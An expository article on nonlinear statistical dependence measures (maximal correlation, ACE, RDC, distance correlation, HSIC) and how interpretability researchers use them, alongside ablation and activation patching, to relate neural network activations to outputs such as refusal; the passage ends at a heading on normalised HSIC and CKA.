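# Nonlinear statistical dependence measures for relating internal representations to model outputs

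## What does it mean to measure dependence between a representation and an output?

A dependence measure is a number that expresses how strongly two varying quantities are related. The best-known example, Pearson's correlation coefficient, detects only straight-line relations, while nonlinear measures also detect relations of other shapes. Researchers use nonlinear measures to find which parts of a neural network's internal activity vary with its output. To do this, they only need to run the network on many inputs, record the internal activity and output each time, and compare the two.

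### The two variables

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers called activations. A *representation is* this vector at one layer, or a chosen part of it, and a *unit* is one coordinate, such as a single neuron. If the inputs are drawn at random from a collection of prompts or images, the representation becomes a random variable, X, and whatever we want to relate it to becomes a second random variable, Y, the *output variable*. Each input gives one sample of the pair. The randomness comes from the choice of input, so the network itself can be deterministic. A dependence score therefore describes a network together with a collection of inputs. For example, a neuron that only distinguishes French from English text is constant on an all-English collection, so it is independent of every output variable there.

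The representation X may be one unit, a group of units or a whole layer with thousands of coordinates. Even with language models of modest size, Li and Subramani (2026) had between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons per model to score in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* The output Y may be a class label, a logit (the raw score a network gives to one possible answer before the scores become probabilities), a text answer, or a behaviour score such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance.

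The correct answer and the network's own answer are different output variables, but they are easily confused. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, on the same hidden states to predict either the model's own answer or the first digit of the true sum. In the deeper layers, the probes recovered the true digit with high accuracy, even when the model answered wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right candidate with accuracy 0.739, or 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had picked the wrong one. A strong relation between a representation and the true label therefore shows that the information is present, but the model may still fail to use it.

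A model's output can also depend on features that are unrelated to the true target. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to 20 random features and an unrelated random target, and the model overfitted. A score based on prediction error over fresh data showed no relevant features, while a score based on the model's own predictions showed which features it relied on. These features were inputs rather than activations, but the same reasoning applies to activations, so studying what a network does requires using the network's own output as Y.

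### Independence and Pearson correlation

X and Y are independent when the probability of every pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y). Put differently, learning X leaves the distribution of Y as it was. Any departure from this, however odd its shape, is dependence. Pearson's coefficient looks for one kind of departure:

$$r(X,Y)=\frac{E[XY]-E[X]\,E[Y]}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

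Here E is the average over the distribution and σ is the standard deviation. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and it equals −1 or 1 only when the points fall exactly on a straight line. It is 0 whenever the two variables are independent, but it can also be 0 when they are dependent, as a small example shows.

Let X be a unit that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probability one third each, and let Y = X². The joint probabilities are these:

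| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| X = 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², the Pearson correlation between them is 0 even though X completely determines Y. The average of X is 0, and the product XY equals X³, which equals X for these three values, so its average is also 0. If X and Y were independent, the pair (0, 0) would have probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but its actual probability is 1/3. The correlation misses this dependence because Y falls as X goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as X goes from 0 to 1, so the two slopes cancel. A network could have a unit like this if it raised the unit's activation for one kind of harmful request, lowered it for another, and refused both. Ranking units by their correlation with refusal would put this unit at the bottom of the list.

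The failure does not require symmetry. Alfréd Rényi's *On Measures of Dependence* (1959) pairs a variable x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, with 5x³ − 3x, a curve that rises, falls and rises again. Their correlation is also 0.

### Estimates, bias and the permutation baseline

So far the probabilities were known, but with a real network we have only n recorded pairs. We must therefore distinguish the population value of a measure, which depends on the full joint distribution, from the estimate computed from those pairs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical terms *estimand* for the quantity that would answer the question and *estimator* for the procedure that approximates it. An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true value, and its *variance* describes how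 much it scatters from one sample to the next. More data shrinks the variance and usually the bias, though sometimes very slowly.

Squared correlation makes the bias easy to see. If X and Y are independent, the true value is 0, but the average estimate from n samples is 1/(n − 1), or 0.1 with 11 samples and 0.01 with 101. The signed coefficient is unbiased in this case because its positive and negative errors cancel, but squaring makes all the errors positive. Most nonlinear measures also have a minimum of 0 and the same bias, so a positive score alone is not evidence of dependence.

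The standard remedy is a *permutation baseline*, which involves repeatedly shuffling the outputs among the fixed representations and recomputing the score each time. Shuffling breaks the pairing but preserves everything else about the two variables, so the shuffled scores show what chance alone produces at this sample size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends computing the p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and k is the number that score at least as high as the real data. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

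Subtracting the average shuffled score from the real one corrects only for the bias the score would have if the variables were independent. In the running example with 101 samples, the squared correlation averages about 0.005, half the shuffled average of 0.01, so a unit that determines the output scores slightly lower than noise on this measure.

Scoring many units at once also produces false positives. At a 5 per cent threshold, about 11,500 of 229,376 neurons would pass by chance even if none had any relation to the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which uncorrected brain-imaging statistics appeared to show a dead fish responding to photographs of people. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. On 300 film-review sentences, some directions in the model's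 activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove those findings. One convenient way to do this is to record the highest score that any unit reaches in each shuffle and compare the real scores with those maxima.

Even a score that passes this test may have little to do with what the network learned. In the same paper, sentiment probes trained on 1,000 sentences beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the pretrained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of the network with random weights. Random layers still preserve much of the information in the text, and a probe can use it. Shuffling the outputs tests whether a relation exists, but testing whether training created it also requires a comparison with the randomised network.

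### What one would want of a measure

Rényi proposed seven requirements for a measure of dependence. It should be defined for every pair of non-constant variables. It should be symmetric in the two variables and lie between 0 and 1. It should be 0 exactly when they are independent, and 1 whenever either is a function of the other. Relabelling a variable's values one-to-one should leave the score unchanged, so an activation and its cube should get the same score. For jointly normal variables, the score should equal the absolute Pearson correlation. Absolute Pearson correlation satisfies only three of the seven: symmetry, range and, trivially, the last. Maximal correlation, the largest Pearson correlation obtainable after transforming each variable by any function, satisfies them all. Any measure that satisfies all seven must give the running example a score of 1.

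Rényi's requirements rule out continuity, a property that anyone working from samples would want, in which small changes in the distribution produce small changes in the score. Suppose X and Y are independent and Y is either 0 or 1. Replacing the tenth decimal place of X with the value of Y barely changes the joint distribution, but it makes Y a function of X, so the score must jump from 0 to 1. In *Rényi 100, Quantitative and Qualitative (In)dependence*, Arató, Katona and colleagues (2021) require continuity instead, and prove that no measure can combine it with invariance under every one-to-one relabelling. Their shorter list still requires that a score of 0 mean independence, but it requires invariance only under shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and reserves a score of 1 for variables that such a transformation carries into each other. Distance correlation, which compares distances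 between samples, meets these requirements. Squaring is not one of these transformations, so the running example must score below 1 on distance correlation. Two valid measures can therefore give the same unit different scores.

The requirements that matter for a dependence measure depend on its use. *On Quantifying Dependence* (Reimherr and Nicolae, 2013) separates three uses: detecting that a relation exists, ranking several relations by strength, and summarising one relation in an interpretable number. For the last, it requires only that the measure exist for the variables in question, run from 0 to 1, and have a clear interpretation at every value in between. It drops symmetry, invariance and even the rule that 0 must imply independence. Much of the work on networks ranks units to find the ones that matter most. A guarantee about the score of 0 helps little with this, because a ranking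 needs scores such as 0.3 and 0.4 to be comparable across units whose relations to the output have different shapes. None of Rényi's requirements ensures that they are.

Symmetry is also of doubtful value when one variable is a representation and the other an output, because a symmetric measure gives one number for both directions of prediction, and the two may differ. In the running example X determines Y, but learning that Y = 1 leaves X equally likely to be −1 or 1. *An Interpretable Measure for Quantifying Predictive Dependence between Continuous Random Variables* (Assunção, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) includes a continuous version of this example with a little noise. Its measure, the relative gain in predicting one variable from knowing the other, is 0.913 for predicting Y from X and 0.696 for predicting X from Y.

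### Changing the activations instead

Unlike the methods above, which only use observations of the network, *ablation* intervenes on it by replacing a unit's activation with a constant or uninformative value and measuring the change in the output. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over a data set, its value on an unrelated input, or a constant found by optimisation; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares all four. The choice matters even in the running example. Suppose the network computes Y by squaring X. Setting X to 0, which is also its mean, changes the output on two thirds of inputs. Setting it to 1 changes the output on one third, and drawing its value from a random other input changes it on four ninths.

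*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one recorded on another, chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that the model handles the landmark at that place. Zeroing the same activation could disturb the output for many other reasons, for instance because the activation also carries the fact that the sentence is in English. Any score obtained by changing activations, whether by patching or zeroing, measures *interventional importance*.

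These scores need baselines too. Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani compared each set of components that seemed responsible for a task with a random set of the same size and make-up. For most tasks, removing the chosen set did more damage. But when the components were whole attention heads and processing blocks, removing the set found for a different task did almost as much damage. Under one of their two selection methods, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. So an intervention can show that a component affects the output without showing that its role is specific to the task.

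Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This is a stronger claim, but it still doesn't identify the mechanism.

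Hidden vectors can contain a recognisable pattern and still have little effect on a model's accuracy. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut, a way of training a language model to do its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. On a task that involves following links between concepts, they reproduced an earlier finding that the vectors contain a pattern resembling a step-by-step search. But removing the vectors lowered accuracy only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, and copying their original values into a run on a different prompt recovered none of the original behaviour. On arithmetic problems, however, removing the vectors cut accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, so such vectors can matter a great deal.

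Despite results like these, researchers still use dependence measures, largely because they take less computation than interventions. Patching in its basic form takes a separate run of the model for every component, and there can be hundreds of thousands of neurons. One pass over the inputs records every unit at once, and any number of measures can then use the same recordings. Since a dependence score only shows that a unit and the output vary together, the central question is how often the units with the highest scores are also the ones that change the output most when intervened on.

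## What does maximal correlation measure, and how is it computed?

Maximal correlation, the measure that meets all seven of Rényi's requirements, is written as follows:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(X,Y)=\sup_{f,\,g}\; r\big(f(X),\,g(Y)\big)$$

Here f and g can be any functions for which f(X) and g(Y) have finite, non-zero variance, and sup (supremum) is the smallest number that the correlation does not exceed for any choice of f and g. Statisticians also call maximal correlation HGR, after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, who wrote about it in 1935, 1941 and 1959.

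In the running example (Y = X²), squaring X and leaving Y alone gives two identical variables, so HGR is 1. For jointly normal variables, no transformation improves on the absolute Pearson correlation. HGR is never negative, because replacing f with −f reverses the sign of the correlation. As *Statistical dependence* (2018) points out, it therefore cannot distinguish positive from negative dependence. Inspecting the functions themselves does distinguish them, since a plot of f against a unit's activation shows whether refusals become more common as the activation rises or, as in the running example, at both extremes.

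### The singular value form

For variables with finitely many values, HGR comes from a standard matrix calculation. Divide each entry of the joint probability table by the square root of the product of its row and column totals:

$$K(x,y)=\frac{P(x,y)}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(y)}}$$

A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into components, each with a strength (the singular value), a vector over the rows and a vector over the columns. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the largest value of uᵀKv over all vectors u and v of length 1. The next, σ₂, is the largest value over vectors perpendicular to that first pair. Kinjo and Ohkubo (2026), in *Maximal correlation and optimal transformations of probability distributions in tensor-train format*, derive HGR from this as follows. For any functions f and g, let u(x) = √P(x) f(x) and v(y) = √P(y) g(y). The square roots cancel:

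$$u^{\mathsf T}Kv=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,f(x)\,g(y)=E[f(X)\,g(Y)]$$

The vector u has length 1 exactly when E[f(X)²] = 1, and the same holds for v and g. Under that condition the average cannot exceed 1, and the constant functions f = g = 1 reach it. So σ₁ is 1 for every table and does not measure dependence. For the average to be a correlation, f and g must also have mean 0, which means u and v must be perpendicular to the vectors of the constant functions. The largest average under this constraint is σ₂, so HGR equals σ₂. Dividing the singular vectors for σ₂ by √P(x) and √P(y) gives the best f and g.

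Suppose that a unit is either on or off, that a model either refuses or complies, and that the joint probabilities are these:

| | Refuses | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The top left entry of K is 0.3/√(0.5 × 0.4), and the whole matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.671&0.365\\0.224&0.730\end{pmatrix}$$

In a two-by-two matrix, the product of the singular values is the absolute value of the determinant. Since σ₁ is 1, HGR is 0.671 × 0.730 − 0.365 × 0.224 = 0.408. The Pearson correlation is also 0.408. *Node-private community estimation in stochastic block models* (2026) notes that every function of a two-valued variable is a linear function of it, so HGR always equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation when both variables are binary.

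If only the output is binary, g makes no difference, so the search is only over f. The best f(X) is the probability of a refusal given the activation, and HGR is the standard deviation of that probability divided by the standard deviation of Y. For example, if the refusal probability is 0.2 for half the activations and 0.8 for the other half, HGR is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. HGR is easy to interpret for refusals and other yes-or-no behaviours because its square is the share of the output's variance that the unit predicts.

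When the output has more than two possible values, there are further singular values after σ₂. Each is the correlation between another pair of functions, one of X and one of Y, that are uncorrelated with those in the earlier pairs. The singular values after σ₁ are all 0 exactly when X and Y are independent. If X determines an output with m possible values, m − 1 of the singular values after σ₁ equal 1. The full list therefore gives more information than HGR alone, which is σ₂.

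### Ways of computing it

The oldest widely used method is alternating conditional expectations (ACE), which Breiman and Friedman published in 1985. For a fixed f, the best g(y) is the average of f(X) over the cases where Y = y, rescaled to variance 1. For a fixed g, the best f is the rescaled average of g(Y) given X. ACE repeats these two updates until the functions stop changing. Each update multiplies by the matrix K or its transpose, so the component with the largest remaining singular value gradually dominates. Kinjo and Ohkubo show that convergence slows as the ratio σ₃/σ₂ approaches 1.

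The result can depend on the starting function. In the running example, the average of X is 0 both when Y = 0 and when Y = 1, so starting from f(x) = x produces a constant g and the procedure stalls. Starting from g(y) = y instead gives X², up to shift and scale, in one step.

Continuous activations may never repeat exactly across samples, so ACE averages over samples with nearby values. This works for a single unit, but in a layer with thousands of coordinates, hardly any samples are near one another, and the original algorithm restricts f to a sum of functions, one per coordinate. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Unsupervised Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Data* (Huang, Xu and Zheng, 2019) uses neural networks because limited samples rarely give accurate conditional averages in high dimension.

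Kernel canonical correlation analysis (CCA) limits the search to smooth functions built from a kernel, which is a similarity score between pairs of samples. These functions replace the weighted sums in ordinary CCA, which finds the weighted sum of one set of variables that correlates best with a weighted sum of another. The kernel version works on vectors as well as single units, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of samples. In *The Randomized Dependence Coefficient*, Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf (2013) measured a running time of 166 seconds for one score on 1,000 samples.

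Their own method, the randomized dependence coefficient (RDC), approximates the kernel version cheaply:

1. Replace every value by its rank among the samples, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Stretching or squeezing an activation's scale then has no effect.
2. Pass the ranks through a small number of sine and cosine functions with random frequencies and offsets. The experiments used ten random draws for each variable.
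3. Run ordinary CCA on the two resulting sets of features and report the largest correlation.

On 10,000 samples, RDC took 0.056 seconds, ACE 0.078 and distance correlation 59.6. At those speeds, scoring 229,376 neurons one at a time would take about three and a half hours with RDC and 158 days with distance correlation. RDC was worse than some competitors at detecting noisy straight lines, because it fitted the noise, and step functions, because smooth waves approximate them poorly. A unit's relationship to the output is a step function when the output is related only to whether the unit passes a threshold.

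Neural estimators train one network to represent f and another to represent g. In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020) standardise both networks' outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 on each batch of data, then use gradient ascent to increase the average product of the two outputs. Both inputs can be vectors, so the method applies to whole layers. *The Normalized Cross Density Functional* (2022) describes a variant in which the networks take turns training on each other's output, much as in ACE. When Y is a class label, g is just one number per class, so it doesn't need a network.

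Finding several pairs of functions at once is harder, because each function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Imposing this condition exactly means repeatedly standardising whole sets of features, a step known as whitening. The soft-HGR objective, from *An Efficient Approach to Informative Feature Extraction from Multimodal Data* (2018), replaces it with a penalty. The closely related H-score has, for one pair of functions with mean 0, the form

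$$H(f,g)=E[f(X)\,g(Y)]-\tfrac12\,E[f(X)^2]\,E[g(Y)^2]$$

If the best standardised f and g are multiplied by constants whose product is c, the H-score is cσ₂ − c²/2, which is largest at c = σ₂, where it equals σ₂²/2. Maximising the H-score therefore finds these functions up to scale, and HGR is the square root of twice the maximum. With k pairs, the maximum is half the sum of the k largest squared singular values after σ₁. This objective alone leaves the k functions mixed together. *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space* (Xu and Zheng, 2023) separates them by adding up the scores of the first pair, the first two pairs and so on, which orders the functions by strength.

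### Why the estimate is too high

Maximising over all functions works when the distribution is known, but it fails on a sample, as Lopez-Paz and colleagues show. Suppose we draw n pairs of independent continuous variables, so the true HGR is 0. No two values of X coincide, so some function f maps each xᵢ to the rank of its paired yᵢ. If g maps each yᵢ to its own rank, then f and g give identical values on the sample, and their correlation is 1. A permutation baseline does not help, because every shuffled score is also 1.

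Every practical method therefore restricts the functions, through smoothing, a kernel, a few random features or a network of limited size. This reduces the bias but does not remove it. Suppose f can be any weighted sum of 20 features of the activation, and Y is a binary output independent of the activation. The squared correlation of the best-fitting sum averages the number of features divided by n − 1, where n is the number of samples. A typical score is therefore about 0.45 with 101 samples and about 0.045 with 10,001, although the true value is 0. Once there are as many features as samples, the fit can be perfect.

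To remove this error, one can fit f and g on part of the samples, freeze them, and compute their Pearson correlation on the remaining samples. If X and Y are independent, this held-out score averages 0 for any fitted f and g. If they are dependent, the true correlation of the frozen functions cannot exceed HGR, because they are only one candidate pair. The held-out score is therefore a lower bound on HGR, apart from sampling noise. It should keep its sign, because taking the absolute value or squaring it biases it upwards.

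The lower bound is tighter for some units than for others. When two units are equally strongly related to the output but one relation is more intricate, learning a good f for that relation takes more samples, and with too few samples its held-out score is lower. A ranking of units by held-out HGR therefore partly reflects how easy each relation is to learn.

*A new coefficient of correlation* (2019) stated that no known estimator of maximal correlation was consistent (sure to approach the true value as data accumulates) for all distributions. A year later, Grari and colleagues proved that the two-network estimator is consistent. However, their theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists for each desired accuracy. It does not specify how large the network must be for a given data set or guarantee that gradient ascent will find the best weights.

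### A score of 1 from one rare event

Even when HGR is estimated perfectly, it "equals one too easily", as Domanovitz and Erez (2019) put it in *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis*. Suppose a unit exceeds some threshold on exactly those inputs where the model's text answer names a particular small town, which happens on one input in 1,000, and that the activation and the answer are otherwise independent. Let f be 1 when the unit is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 when the answer names the town and 0 otherwise. These functions agree on every input, so their correlation is 1 and so is HGR.

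Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other, gives a very different number. All that the activation reveals about the answer is whether the event occurred, so the mutual information is the uncertainty of that event:

$$-0.001\log_2 0.001-0.999\log_2 0.999\approx 0.011\ \text{bits}$$

If a unit always identifies which of two equally likely answers the model gives, its mutual information with the output is 1 bit. This is almost 90 times the mutual information for a unit that perfectly predicts whether the model gives an answer of probability 0.001, but HGR is 1 in both cases. With a little noise, HGR for the rare answer stays high and the mutual information stays low. If the unit's event and the answer's event each have probability 0.001 and coincide nine times in ten, HGR is 0.90 and the mutual information is 0.0095 bits.

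The shared event need not be rare. *A new coefficient of correlation* draws 200 points from two round clusters centred at (0, 0) and (5, 5). A point's cluster can be identified from X, which gives no other information about Y, yet ACE reports 0.99. The paper's own coefficient, which measures how well X predicts the value of Y, is 0.48. Karakasis and Saad (2026) state Witsenhausen's general rule in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. Under mild conditions, which hold whenever either variable has finitely many values, HGR is 1 exactly when some non-constant quantity, even a single yes-or-no fact, can be computed from X alone and also from Y alone.

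HGR is also not additive, because it measures the strongest single relationship between two variables rather than the total amount of information they share. When a representation and an output each consist of two parts, and the first pair of parts is independent of the second pair, the HGR of the whole is the larger of the two pairs' values. A layer with 100 units, each with HGR 0.3 to its own independent aspect of the answer, would therefore have an HGR of 0.3, while its mutual information would be 100 times that of one unit.

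HGR can help interpretability researchers find rare features, such as a neuron that responds to one unusual topic and always accompanies one unusual answer. HGR would rank this neuron at the top, while mutual information would rank it near the bottom. But a neuron that tracks the whole answer would also rank at the top, and the HGR score does not distinguish the two.

Finite samples make rare features even harder to measure. If the unusual answer occurs on one input in a sample of 1,000, about 229 of 229,376 unrelated neurons will by chance have their highest activation on that input, and a threshold function gives each of them a sample correlation of 1. Held-out data helps only if the event occurs there too, because otherwise f and g are constant on the held-out inputs and their correlation is undefined. If the event has probability 0.001, a held-out set of 1,000 inputs has a 37 per cent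 chance of containing no instance.

The problem depends heavily on the output variable. Suppose the same unit is above its threshold on one input in 1,000, and the model always refuses those inputs and refuses half of the others. With refusal as Y, HGR is only 0.03, because the rare event cannot be inferred from a refusal. A transformation can single out a few of the many possible values of a text answer or logit, but a common yes-or-no behaviour has no rare value to single out.

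One remedy for numerical outputs is to transform X but leave Y on its original scale. This gives the correlation ratio, which is the standard deviation of the average of Y given X, divided by the standard deviation of Y. Domanovitz and Erez consider two numbers whose binary digits are all independent except for the last, which they share. For eleven-digit numbers, HGR is 1 but the correlation ratio is 0.0008, which better reflects how little knowing one number helps predict the size of the other. However, the correlation ratio can be 0 for dependent variables, as it is when one predicts X from Y in the running example. Domanovitz and Erez therefore propose an intermediate measure that allows only increasing transformations of Y that are never too flat or too steep. They had no algorithm for it, so they approximated it with a modified ACE.

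### Maximal correlation and learned features

Theory gives a reason to expect maximal correlation functions inside trained classifiers. In *Dependence Induced Representations*, Xu and Zheng (2024) let X be the network's input and Y the correct label, and collect all the optimal functions of X with non-zero singular values into one vector, f\*(X). They show that f\*(X) retains all the information X contains about Y and nothing else, so two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same f\*. They also define a family of losses for which the best features are functions of f\*. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers and language models, belongs to this family in a suitably regularised form, and so does the hinge loss of support vector machines.

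Suppose a network's features differ between two inputs that have the same label probabilities. Replacing both feature vectors with their average, weighted by how often each input occurs, leaves the average agreement between features and labels unchanged. Because the rest of the loss is convex in the features, the replacement cannot increase the loss. So some best solution depends on the input only through the label probabilities, and hence only through f\*. With a small penalty on the size of the features, every best solution has this form. Different losses in the family produce different functions of the same f\*.

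The theorem also accounts for *neural collapse*, in which a classifier trained for long enough gives nearly the same final-layer features to all training images of the same class. If the training set has no repeated images, each image determines its label, so both f\* and the best features must depend only on the label.

The theorem assumes ideal training, with finitely many possible inputs, a network that can represent any function, and a loss at its true minimum. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it describes the last hidden layer, and Y is the label in the training data, which may differ from the network's prediction. The theorem doesn't specify how f\* is spread over individual neurons. A single neuron may compute any function of f\*, including one with a low HGR, so the theorem doesn't justify ranking neurons by HGR.

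Researchers have rarely used HGR to interpret trained models. *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets* (2019) mentions interpreting deep networks as an important use of maximal correlation functions, but most applications use HGR in the training objective. For example, *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) trains features to minimize their maximal correlation with one another.

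Grari and colleagues also aimed to remove dependence, but their work comes closer to interpretation. In a synthetic task, they measured HGR between a network's hidden representation and a sensitive attribute S that should not influence its predictions. Ordinary training gave an HGR of 0.52 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. Adding HGR to the loss as a penalty reduced these to 0.05 and 68 per cent. They had built the data so that one input coordinate depended on the sine of S, and the learned function of S, g, closely matched a sine curve after ordinary training but not after training with the penalty.

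A dependence score alone cannot recover the form of a relation in this way. Kinjo and Ohkubo give a larger example from physics, a model of interacting magnets with 2³² possible configurations, in which the magnets are divided into two groups. Their algorithm found that the function of one group most correlated with the other depends only on the first group's total magnetisation, which physicists already use to describe this system. It found this without this quantity being specified in advance. They used an exact formula for the probabilities, but no such formula exists for a language model's activations, so f and g have to be estimated from samples.

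## How do distance correlation and HSIC work?

Estimates of maximal correlation are too high because they involve a search for the best pair of functions. Distance correlation and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) need no such search. They measure whether pairs of inputs with similar activations also have similar outputs. Distance correlation uses the distance between the two inputs' activations and the distance between their outputs, while HSIC uses similarities. The distance or similarity between two vectors is a single number however many coordinates they have, so both measures apply to whole layers as well as to single units.

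### Distance covariance and distance correlation

Take three independent inputs with values (X, Y), (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″), and write |X − X′| for the ordinary straight-line distance. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced the distance covariance, whose square is

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)=E\big[|X-X'|\,|Y-Y'|\big]+E|X-X'|\;E|Y-Y'|-2\,E\big[|X-X'|\,|Y-Y''|\big]$$

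If X and Y are independent, the first and last averages both equal the product in the middle, so the total is 0. In the running example (Y = X²), the first average is 4/9, the middle product is 8/9 × 4/9 = 32/81, and the last average is 10/27. The squared distance covariance is therefore 4/9 + 32/81 − 20/27 = 8/81.

Distance correlation (dCor) puts this on a scale from 0 to 1, much as Pearson's coefficient does for ordinary covariance:

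$$\mathrm{dCor}^2(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,X)\;\mathrm{dCov}^2(Y,Y)}}$$

The recipe for n recorded samples has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every two representations and put the results in an n-by-n matrix. Do the same for the outputs.
2. Double-centre each matrix: from every entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix. Call the results A and B.
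3. Multiply A and B entry by entry and average the n² products. This gives the squared distance covariance.
4. Divide by the square root of the average squared entry of A times the average squared entry of B. Then take the square root of the result.

With one sample for each value of X in the running example, in the order −1, 0, 1, the centred matrices are

$$A=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}-10&2&8\\2&-4&2\\8&2&-10\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}-2&4&-2\\4&-8&4\\-2&4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

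The nine products average 8/81, as before. The only negative products come from pairing −1 with 1, where the activations are far apart but the outputs are the same. The squared entries average 40/81 for A and 16/81 for B, so the squared distance correlation is 8/√640 ≈ 0.316 and the distance correlation is about 0.56.

That is a low score for a unit that determines the output. Suppose another unit, the *threshold unit*, also takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the model refuses whenever this unit is 0 or 1. The threshold unit also fully determines refusal, and the model again refuses two thirds of the time. Both units have a maximal correlation of 1, but the threshold unit has a distance correlation of 0.89. Ranking units by distance correlation therefore favours those with a monotonic relation to the output.

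### Why a score of zero means independence

The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of X is φ_X(t) = E[e^{itX}], the average of a wave of frequency t over the distribution of X. Taken over all frequencies, it determines the distribution completely. X and Y are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function φ_XY(t, u) equals φ_X(t)φ_Y(u) at every pair of frequencies. For two single numbers, Székely and colleagues defined the squared distance covariance as a weighted total of the squared differences:

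$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{\pi^2}\iint\frac{|\varphi_{XY}(t,u)-\varphi_X(t)\,\varphi_Y(u)|^2}{t^2u^2}\,dt\,du$$

The weight 1/(t²u²) is positive everywhere, so any difference at any frequency makes the total positive. The integral of (1 − cos tx)/(πt²) over all t equals |x|, which turns the double integral into the averages of distances above. In the running example, the difference is (2/9)(1 − cos t)(1 − e^{iu}), and its weighted total is again 8/81. The same argument works for vectors with a suitably adjusted weight, provided the average distances are finite.

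For a yes-or-no output, distance covariance also has a more direct interpretation. Let U and U′ be activations on two independent inputs that the model refuses, V and V′ activations on two that it answers, and p the probability of refusal. The squared distance covariance is then 2p²(1 − p)² times

$$D=2E|U-V|-E|U-U'|-E|V-V'|$$

Statisticians call D the energy distance. It compares distances between the two groups with distances inside each group, and it is 0 only when the groups have the same distribution. In the running example, D is 1 and p is 2/3, which gives 8/81 again.

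### HSIC

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two values and equals the dot product of two feature vectors, one computed from x and one from x′. With the linear kernel, the feature vector is x itself. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The kernel is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart, at a rate set by the *bandwidth* s. Its feature vectors have infinitely many entries, but the formula gives their dot product without computing the vectors themselves. Kernels also exist for text strings, so Y can be a text answer.

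Now imagine a table with one row for each feature of X and one column for each feature of Y, in which every entry is the covariance of the two features. This table, which may be infinite, is the *cross-covariance operator*. HSIC, which *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) proposed, is the sum of its squared entries. With linear kernels and two single variables, the table has one entry, so HSIC is the squared covariance. In general, let k be the kernel for the representation and l the kernel for the output. With the shorthand a = k(X, X′), b = l(Y, Y′) and c = l(Y, Y″), the sum works out to

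$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)=E[ab]+E[a]\,E[b]-2\,E[ac]$$

This is the formula for squared distance covariance with kernels in place of distances. The usual estimate from n samples is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

K is an n-by-n matrix of the similarities between every pair of representations (unrelated to the K used for maximal correlation), and L is the same kind of matrix for the outputs. H has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides double-centres it, as in step 2 of distance correlation. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the centred K and the centred L. Some papers divide by n² instead, which makes little difference in large samples.

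### Normalised HSIC and CKA

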